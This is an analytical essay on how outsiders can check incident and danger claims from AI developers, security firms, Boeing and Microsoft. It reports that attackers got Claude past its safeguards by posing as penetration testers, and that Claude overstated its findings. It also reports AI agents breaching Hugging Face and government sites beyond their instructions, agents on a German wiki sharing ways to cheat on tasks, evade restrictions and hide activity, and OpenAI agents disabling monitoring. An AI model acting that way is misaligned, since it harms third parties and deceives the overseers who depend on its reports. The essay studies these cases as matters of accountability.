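Firms that sell protection against hackers also publish free reports on the attackers they track. Scholars and officials rely heavily on these reports because they are often the only public evidence. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined which attacks were covered in 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They focused mainly on attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities. These people can face prison or worse if a government reads their messages,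 but they can rarely pay for protection.

Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Such an attack was the main subject of 22 reports and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned one in passing. Eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and only two of those mentioned civil society.

These percentages prove little by themselves, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The reports on APT28, a Russian hacking group, are better evidence. The security firm SecureWorks studied one of the group's campaigns in 2016 and found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society, second only to the military. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

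Another firm's report on a different group listed the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. But the report's technical appendix included a web address containing "tibetnews", which suggests that the group also targeted Tibetan activists.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that the firms are biased in which threats they choose to report, but don't accuse them of making anything up. The free reports advertise paid services, so firms prefer to write about new techniques, important victims and notorious attackers. When the firms blamed a government for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres blamed those three in 6 cases and other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, in 11.

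Accurate reports can mislead when some attacks are less likely to be reported than others. Suppose that 40 of every 100 attacks hit civil society, and that firms report one in twenty of those and one in five of the rest. They would publish 2 reports about civil society and 12 about everyone else. Someone who read them all would conclude that civil society suffers about 14% of attacks rather than 40%. Being more sceptical of each report wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from the attacks that went unreported.

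Some of the gap may exist because firms don't see every attack. A firm probably gets little data from activists who don't buy its products, so it may never learn that they were attacked. Maschmeyer and colleagues also have a stake in their conclusion. One of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, a research centre whose reports are the starting point for all three case studies. The paper urges foundations to do more about threats to civil society, and several foundations funded the research. The authors declare no conflict of interest, but they acknowledge that independent centres have their own selection bias towards civil society. They also published their dataset, so readers can check the counts.

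### The charge that danger claims are marketing

An AI developer can gain from both alarm and reassurance. If it calls its model dangerous, customers may conclude that the model is powerful, and governments may ask the company to help write the rules. Calling the model safe lets the company release it. A developer can also make both claims at once by describing a frightening ability and then saying that its safeguards contain it.

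Critics often dismiss alarming threat claims as marketing. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its Claude models to run an espionage campaign. Kostas T, a security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". He complained that Anthropic had spent the whole report showing off what its AI could do and had given defenders nothing to work with.

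Anthropic's report resembles the security firms' reports that Maschmeyer and colleagues studied, which typically describe a threat and then promote products that deal with it. It ends by urging security teams to try using AI for defence, and says that Anthropic wants Claude to help them.

The developers' defenders can reply that this is a risky way to advertise, and that a company that only wanted publicity could make a safer claim. Anthropic had to admit that hackers had used prompts to get past its model's safeguards, and it even raised the question of why it should go on releasing such models. A company that calls its own product dangerous also invites regulation and lawsuits, and may have to restrict what customers can do with the product.

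An action that costs a company money makes its claim about a threat more believable only if the company would be less willing to take that action when the claim is false. Publishing a report costs little and attracts attention whether or not the danger is as great as the company says. Holding back a profitable model is better evidence, because the company loses revenue for as long as it does so. But a developer may not lose much by limiting access if it is short of computing power or wants its model to seem exclusive.

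### What outsiders could check about the espionage campaign

Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. Their software, built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, broke each intrusion into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

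Some of the alarm came from the press. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying Anthropic had claimed that at least 30 organisations were breached, but Anthropic had claimed that 30 were targeted and far fewer were breached.

Anthropic's most striking claim was that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which reached several per second at their peak. A person can't type that fast, so the rate is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it is much weaker evidence for the percentage, which depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude did at least 85% of the work, but the person's part included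 the decision to attack.

The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the attackers' software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. Anthropic's report puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is hard to reconcile with Klein's remark unless that total excludes building the software. Klein also said that the operation would have taken about ten people without AI. That may be a better guide to the danger than the percentage, though it is only his estimate. Other researchers also questioned the percentage, according to *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

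Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for on their own networks. He added that the techniques were off the shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack. But she said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable Claude's output was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

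Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Keeping indicators private can be reasonable, because publishing them also tells the attackers what to change. But then only those organisations can check the claim, and the public depends on them to report what they found. SC Media noted that such reports can take time, because victims may want to finish their own investigations and governments coordinate before they publicly blame anyone.

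A victim that found the same intruders in its own logs would have a separate record of the attack, as Hugging Face did in 2026. Later reports from Anthropic itself can't replace such a record. This includes the September 2026 report on misuse, which Malpedia lists as related to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Outsiders would find it even harder to check who was behind the campaign. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the group kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but he couldn't reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, since that company could watch what it was doing. She suggested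 that the group may have wanted the attention. That would fit Anthropic's conclusion, but someone less convinced that the group was Chinese could see the odd choice of model as a reason for doubt.

The report's account of Claude's errors is easier to believe, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would hardly invent it. Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its results during the attacks. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything.

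The general claim that AI can do much of a hacker's work is plausible. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The critics it quotes objected to how Anthropic described the campaign and how much the company left out, but none denied that the campaign took place.

Anthropic went beyond its evidence in one respect. It wrote that the case probably reflected how attackers were using other companies' leading models too, though it acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used. The claim may be true, but it is convenient for Anthropic because it makes the company's failure look like an industry-wide problem.

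The investigators also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the attacks, though they reported that Claude had repeatedly misled the attackers about what it had found. Anthropic doesn't explain in the report how staff checked Claude's analysis.

### How much developers disclose about their own tests

Developers often release a model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. Some cards also include a rating of how dangerous the model is. A low rating makes the release easier to justify, so the developer has an interest in a low rating.

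A low rating often means that testers tried to make the model do something harmful and failed. Like the missing launch sites in 1960, this is negative evidence, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. A team that spends a day and gives the model few tools will probably find less than a team that spends a month and gives it many. The developer usually decides how much time and money its testers get, so readers need to know how the team searched as well as what it found. An outside team with access to the same model can repeat the search, which makes claims about a model's abilities easier to check than claims about a past attack.

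Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders disclose about their tests. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their model releases and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant no evaluation of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

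Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The best-known developers were all well below the outsiders' average, with release reports averaging 1.30 for Google, 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their material. They searched for outside papers on each of the seven subjects and kept only those that had passed peer review, so nearly all of them were bound to contain a detailed evaluation. A developer's report covers a whole model and scores 0 for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure detail rather than accuracy, so a developer could score 3 with a badly designed test, or 0 after running good tests and not publishing the results. Some of the researchers had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. They disclosed this and say they treated all the material the same way.

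Developers' reporting on environmental costs scored an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier group had only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual developers from one model to the next. A company that used to publish its energy use has shown that it can measure it, so it can't easily claim later that it has nothing to report. It might have stopped publishing to hide the size of its models from competitors, or because the figures had become embarrassing.

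Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One gave the second explanation, saying that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common such motives are, but these insiders were admitting something against their own interest.

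Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias, but they can't work out from its answers how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of the developers' reports included anything about those workers' conditions, and outside evaluations hardly covered the subject either.

These findings don't settle whether developers' danger ratings are reliable. The researchers excluded evaluations that outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR had carried out in cooperation with developers, because those evaluations covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. To test the ratings, someone would have to compare a developer's and an outside team's conclusions about the same dangerous ability in the same version of the model, tested with the same tools and safeguards. Otherwise the conclusions could differ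 without either being wrong.

Developers make some claims about their own operations, which an outside team can't check by testing the model. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its models lead, and it used its own models to make the ratings. It isn't obvious whether the company would prefer a high or a low figure. A high figure would advertise Claude and support warnings about the pace of AI development, while a low one would suggest that people are still in charge. The models could also make errors unrelated to Anthropic's interests, such as giving an AI system credit for a colleague's idea. Outside raters could rescore a random sample of the work, much as engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat, but Anthropic would have to let them see its internal records.

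## Investigations in aviation and cybersecurity where the implicated party held the evidence

After a plane crash, the manufacturer usually understands the aircraft better than the investigators do, and after a break-in at a cloud company, the company holds most of the logs. An independent body can lead the investigation, but it will need evidence and expertise from a party that may be to blame. The United States assigned aviation investigations to a permanent agency with legal powers, and cybersecurity investigations to a part-time board that relied on companies to cooperate.

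### How the NTSB became independent

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other major transport accidents in the United States. When Congress created the NTSB in 1967, the agency relied on the Department of Transportation for administrative support. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and approves aircraft designs, belonged to the same department. Investigators often had to ask whether the FAA had missed something, and a finding against the FAA would embarrass the department. Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act in 1974, and the NTSB became fully independent in April 1975.

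The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may come from the same political party. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, but it can't issue regulations or fines. The 1974 Act also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages and restricts the release of cockpit recordings. People who caused an accident therefore have somewhat less to fear from talking to investigators, though claimants' lawyers can still read the NTSB's published factual reports and look for the same evidence elsewhere.

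### The party system

The NTSB invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the airline and the makers of the aircraft and its engines, to join an investigation as "parties". The NTSB's *The Party System* explains the rules. The FAA is always a party, and the NTSB chooses the rest. Each party sends technical staff, who report to the NTSB and work in groups under its investigators. The head of each group writes a factual report, which the parties in the group check for accuracy. Parties can then propose findings of their own, but only the NTSB analyses the facts and decides the probable cause.

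Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants can't take part in NTSB investigations. Party representatives sign a form certifying that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The NTSB says that an organisation it turns away can't appeal.

Under these rules, the manufacturer acts as a witness and the NTSB judges the evidence. But the parties also help decide which components to test and what the results mean, and an investigator who doesn't know the right question to ask may never learn that relevant evidence exists. Salon (1999) objected that the people with the most to lose financially from a crash were helping to determine its cause.

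The main defence of the system is that nobody else knows the aircraft well enough. If a bolt has broken, its maker has the drawings and knows what loads the bolt should withstand. According to Salon, defenders also argued that everyone involved has a conflict of interest and that the rival interests balance out. That is plausible when the parties can blame each other, since an airline would like to find a design fault and the manufacturer poor maintenance. It is less plausible when the weakness is in a design that the manufacturer sold, the FAA approved and the airline chose, because all three might prefer another explanation.

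Passengers' families would often want to find such a weakness, but they cannot take part in the investigation. Green and Pounian make this complaint in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* (2016), an article about a federal appeals court's ruling that nobody can challenge the NTSB's findings of probable cause in court. Their law firm represents crash victims, so they would gain if victims had a larger role, but the exclusion they describe is in the NTSB's own rules.

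In the late 1990s the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the agency, including its use of parties. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, but warned that its inherent conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. They also suggested letting claimants and their lawyers ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding if a lawsuit had turned up new evidence. Families could then use the documents that courts force companies to hand over.

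Lebow and colleagues were at least as worried about the NTSB's own capacity. They found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened its ability to lead investigations. The agency had about 400 staff and a budget of $57 million at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). An agency that can't run its own tests has to rely more on the parties' tests, so its funding affects its independence.

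The argument continued after the study, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) still listed the NTSB's heavy reliance on interested experts as an issue that Congress might examine, along with worries that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the NTSB to get more of its technical help from government laboratories and universities. Those institutions could test a metal part in place of the parties, but they would know much less about how a particular factory keeps its records.

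### Boeing's briefing in 2024

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. Two days later, Boeing signed the party agreement for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. The agreement barred Boeing from releasing investigative information without the NTSB's approval and from giving outsiders its own analysis of the accident. The NTSB reminded Boeing of these restrictions in March.

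On June 25 a Boeing executive discussed the accident at a press briefing. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to the company's chief executive that she had released non-public information and speculated about causes, and that some of what she released was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB. If a party tells journalists something it hasn't told investigators, it has done more than breach confidence, because parties are included in an investigation to supply that information.

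The NTSB also objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug. Blaming one worker would distract from how the factory assigned and checked the work, which is the company's responsibility. The NTSB said it was looking for the probable cause and did not blame individuals. In the same letter, it complained that Boeing's chief engineer had said a different incident, still under investigation, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing".

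The letter is limited as evidence because the NTSB didn't list which details from the briefing were wrong and which were just new to it. The NTSB also has its own interest, since it wants to be the only one speaking publicly about an accident until it finishes investigating. That policy prevents parties from spreading convenient theories, but it also leaves the public with little to compare the NTSB's account with for a year or more.

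The NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that Boeing would remain a party to the investigation but would no longer see the information investigators produced. The agency said it would subpoena the company to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. The agency also notified the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an earlier agreement.

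The NTSB had considered removing Boeing from the investigation entirely. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests that the agency may have kept Boeing because it needed the expertise of the company's employees. If so, this dependence limited how severely the NTSB could punish Boeing. The milder sanction was workable because the NTSB could still subpoena records and witnesses from Boeing after the company lost most of the benefits of being a party.

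### The Jeju Air crash

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan airport in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit an embankment containing a concrete structure that supported landing antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The country's accident investigation board belonged to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport, which also oversaw airports. The investigators therefore had to decide whether their own ministry should have allowed concrete so close to the end of a runway.

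In July 2025 the investigators planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less damaged of the two engines after a bird strike. The victims' families objected that this would put the blame on the pilots while the concrete remained unexplained, and the investigators called off the briefing. The finding may well be correct, but when a body with a stake in the outcome starts by publishing a true fact about someone else's mistake, the public may settle on a cause before hearing about the body's own role.

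The families demanded that the board leave the ministry, and lawmakers took up bills to move it to the prime minister's office. Congress had made a similar change in the United States fifty years earlier. Such a move would end the ministry's control over the investigators, but they would still need its files on how the airport was designed and approved.

### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

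In May and June 2023, hackers read email in Exchange Online, a Microsoft service that many governments and companies use. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558, and several sources link them to China's government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The US government set up the board in 2022 to learn from major cyber incidents.

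When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make their own tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. It should only have worked for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for company and government accounts too.

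The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It did so on June 15 because it had paid for a premium service that recorded each time someone opened a mailbox, and had written its own rule to look for unusual activity in those records. Few other victims could have done the same. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim, Commerce asked for logs and got only part of what it needed. Microsoft could turn on the detailed records from then on, but it had never collected them for customers who hadn't paid. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had accessed Commerce's data on June 21, but logs it provided later showed access on June 6.

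Outside investigators had similar trouble. British officials couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the detailed logs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, tried to re-create the attack but couldn't forge a token without the stolen key. Microsoft had put off contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts. Wiz, a cloud security company, was able to test one part of Microsoft's account from outside, and concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported.

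### Microsoft's account of the stolen key

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* that it had concluded its technical investigation. It traced the theft of the key to a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves of a program that has failed. Microsoft corrected the post on March 12, 2024.

| | September 2023 | March 2024 |
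|---|---|---|
| **The dump** | A crash dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft hasn't found a dump that contained the key |
| **The software fault** | It let the key get into the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the secure system |
| **The move** | Staff moved the dump to a less secure network, following standard practice | No rule prohibited such a move, so it could have happened |
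| **The theft** | The hackers most probably took the key from there, using an engineer's account | Still the leading hypothesis is that the key left the secure system by mistake and the hackers reached it through that account |

In September, Microsoft expressed uncertainty only about the theft itself. It said it had no logs of the hackers taking the key, but called this the "most probable mechanism". It presented the earlier steps as findings of its investigation, although it had no evidence that the key was ever in a dump. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company had only theorised that this was technically possible. A careful reader would have trusted those earlier steps and doubted only the theft.

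The September post was also reassuring because Microsoft wrote, for one step after another, that it had corrected the issue. The board explained that this mattered to customers because a company that knows how it lost a key can close the gap, but if it doesn't know, the gap may still be open. Customers who believed the post thought Microsoft had found the cause, and they judged the risk of staying with its services accordingly.

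Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that parts of it were wrong. In November it told the board this and said it was considering an update but hadn't decided. The board kept asking, and at one point Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering changes to its public statements would reveal legally privileged information. On March 5 it promised an update in the near future. It published the correction a week later, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the board's report.

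Microsoft's admission to the board was against its own interest, so it is good evidence that Microsoft had no dump containing the key. But for four months Microsoft told only the board investigating it, while customers were still reading the original claim. The timing suggests that the board's questions and coming report prompted the correction, though Microsoft might have published one eventually anyway.

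Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material", and wrote in March that the new information didn't change its advice to customers or the number of victims. It was also still investigating, and may have wanted to correct the post once instead of several times. The board considered the errors material, and its reasoning seems stronger, because Microsoft could have added a sentence in November saying that it hadn't found the dump. None of this shows that anyone at Microsoft meant to mislead in September. An engineering team that has tested many theories may come to regard the best one as a finding, especially if that lets the team say the problem is fixed.

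Commentators at Lawfare thought that the lack of a dump reduced Microsoft's theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible", and that Microsoft seemed committed to the theory even as it became less likely. The board noted that Microsoft didn't withdraw the theory in March either.

### What the board could not establish

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It could not establish how or when the hackers got the key, or whether they had taken others. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them nine months later. Microsoft believed the theft was connected to Storm-0558's 2021 breach of its corporate network through an engineer's account, but it had no direct evidence.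 The start date of the intrusion is also uncertain, because it came from logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days.

CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that the board had no power to subpoena anyone. The Biden administration supported a bill to give it limited subpoena power, with only its federal members voting on subpoenas. A subpoena probably would not have revealed how the intruders obtained the key, because the board wrote that Microsoft cooperated fully, and a subpoena cannot produce logs that were never kept. It would matter more with a company that refused to take part. To address the missing logs, the board recommended that cloud providers keep records of access to such keys for at least two years after a key expires.

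The board based its harshest conclusions partly on facts that Microsoft supplied about itself. Microsoft had stopped replacing its old keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a large outage, and had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old. Admitting this was against Microsoft's interest, but other evidence came from companies that stood to gain. To show that Microsoft lacked protections that were normal elsewhere, the board described the systems of Google, Amazon and Oracle, and cited meetings with those companies as its sources. All three compete with Microsoft and would like customers to think their own security is better. Such claims would be better supported if CISA checked every year which protections each provider uses, as the board recommended.

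### Who sat on the board

About half the board's members were federal officials, and the rest were outside experts, many from the security industry. In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, the board's chair described how it handled conflicts of interest. Industry members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. They disclosed their income and investments, and before each review government ethics lawyers decided who should step aside. The usual deputy chair, Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, recused herself from the Microsoft review because the two companies compete. A handful of other members also recused themselves from that review.

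After the recusals, eight of the twelve members who took part in the review were federal officials. The recusals reduced one conflict but left another, because the government was a victim of the intrusion and three agencies with members on the panel, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, had helped respond to it. The replacement deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, was running a policy institute by then, but he had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and was among the 20 organisations that briefed the board. The board named everyone who took part but didn't publish the lawyers' reasons for clearing them, so an outsider can't tell whether a link like his was trivial.

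Representative Andrew Garbarino objected to this lack of openness. According to MeriTalk, he said there were no clear criteria for choosing members, and that people from industry might court CISA's director for an appointment and end up investigating their competitors. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) noted that all the members were part-time and kept their regular jobs, unlike the NTSB's full-time members. It suggested adding some full-time members for independence, keeping some part-time ones for their current industry knowledge, and creating a public process for handling conflicts.

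In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The dismissals included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a departmental memo inviting the dismissed members to reapply. A former official who had helped create the board later wrote in Lawfare that the administration had kept the executive order behind it but had not appointed new members, and that the telecommunications review was never finished.

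An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the Department of Homeland Security could dismiss all its members with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress. An investigator with so little protection has to worry about officials as well as companies, and a company that expects the investigator to be shut down has less reason to correct its public statements.

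### Cases and rates

The Microsoft case shows how a company can present an unproven theory to customers as a finding and leave it in place after it knows it should be corrected. The case doesn't show how often this happens. Outsiders know about the delay only because the board was questioning Microsoft at the time, and most corporate accounts of security incidents get no such scrutiny. Officials also chose the board's cases for their severity and likely lessons, and the board completed only three reviews. Boeing's briefing is similarly a poor guide to how parties usually behave, because the NTSB had no reason to publish letters to parties that followed the rules.

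Aviation would be the better field in which to estimate a rate, since the NTSB had investigated more than 140,000 incidents by 2015. Researchers could randomly sample those in which manufacturers or airlines had proposed a cause, and count how often the proposal favoured the party that made it and how often the NTSB reached a different conclusion. The NTSB's conclusions would be an imperfect standard, since the parties supplied much of the evidence for them.

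## How AI developers' incidents of 2026 became public

Researchers can't yet sample AI incidents the way they could sample the NTSB's files, because no agency has decades of AI incident records. The next best option is to compare the incidents that became public in 2026 by when each one happened, who noticed it and how long it took to become public.

The table's third column gives the first party known to have noticed each event, and the last gives the number of days from the event to the first public report. A question mark means the accounts cited below don't give the answer. A range of days means the accounts give only a month or a latest possible date.

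| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected heard | When the public learned, and from whom | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 19–20 | Already knew when OpenAI made contact on July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI, that the agents were its own | 5 (10 to OpenAI's statement) |
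| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | From May | The wiki's moderator, by June | Disputed; by August | ? | September 4, from outside researchers and Reuters | 96–126 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI | ? | September 10 | By September 25; the prime minister spoke about it | 84–99 |
| US Education Department site | June 17 | Transluce | ? | September 25, from Transluce | September 25, from Transluce and the *New York Times* | 100 |
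| US securities regulator and Census Bureau sites | Summer | OpenAI | ? | "Recent weeks" before September 25 | September 25, from the *New York Times* and OpenAI | ? |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Transluce | Developer not firmly identified | ? | September 30, from Transluce | 125 and 113 |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic | ? | ? | July 30, from Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
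| Meta's and Google's models in tests by the contractor Irregular | ? | Meta, in its own case; Google's ? | ? | ? | ? | Months, in Meta's case |
| The UK AI Security Institute's own tests | ? | ? | ? | ? | ?, from the institute | ? |
| OpenAI agents disabling monitoring | October 3 and 6 | OpenAI | ? | No outsiders known to be affected | October 20, from OpenAI | 17 and 14 |

### Noticing and telling

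Most of the incidents with known dates became public three or four months after they happened. That delay includes the time before anyone at the company noticed the incident and the time between noticing and disclosing it. Better monitoring shortens only the first period, so it matters which one was long. The Hugging Face row is the only one with firm dates for both.

OpenAI found the attack on its own systems on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI wanted help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had come across. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and only then did OpenAI realise that its own agents were behind the breach. Once OpenAI's staff knew what had happened, they told the victim almost at once. The delay came earlier, when they missed the signs. (California's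 attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, dates the attack from July 9 to July 16, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Counting from July 9 would add two days to each delay.)

In the Australian case, an agent bypassed a digital barrier on a government site holding Medicare statistics, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later and said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. The company found the intrusion during its review of the Hugging Face attack, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed it earlier, the company knew for at most about seven weeks before it told Australia. That would still be a long time to wait before reporting a break-in at a government health site.

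OpenAI sent the notice to a public email address. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and accepted that the company should have contacted officials directly. According to Cumhuriyet, he said that OpenAI had treated the matter as a technical one. His explanation is believable because it doesn't flatter the company, and it suggests that the people who decided how to notify Australia weren't thinking about who needed to know.

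### The German wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May, AI agents began using it as a message board, where they traded ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups and warned one another about the deletions.

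Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, found the pages in late August while searching the web for stray agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters first reported the story on September 4, in an article that NDTV republished as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI confirmed a day later that the agents were its own.

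Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which would mean August or perhaps late July. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack, because computers on its network visited the wiki just before the agents stopped posting. Reuters reported that the visits came after the episode. Even if Mowshowitz has the order right, the visits show only that someone at OpenAI opened the site. That person may not have understood it, or may never have told a manager.

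Both accounts could therefore be true if some staff saw the wiki early in the summer and senior officials heard of it weeks later. There is fairly good evidence that officials knew by August, but it doesn't show whether leaders knew before the July attack. OpenAI could settle this by saying when its leaders learned of the wiki. It did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The European Commission has an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't tell journalists when it arrived.

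Reuters also reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that some investigators inside OpenAI had wanted to look into the wider pattern of such behaviour and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The denial doesn't fully address the allegation, because lawyers could have let staff investigate the wiki freely while discouraging a search for other cases. It is also weak evidence, because OpenAI would probably have denied the allegation whether or not it was true. But readers also can't tell what the four anonymous sources saw firsthand, or whether they had quarrels with the legal team.

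The accusation became more serious as others repeated it. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) says Reuters reported that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. The version of the Reuters story that NDTV published says only that officials kept the incident secret and that a wider inquiry met resistance.

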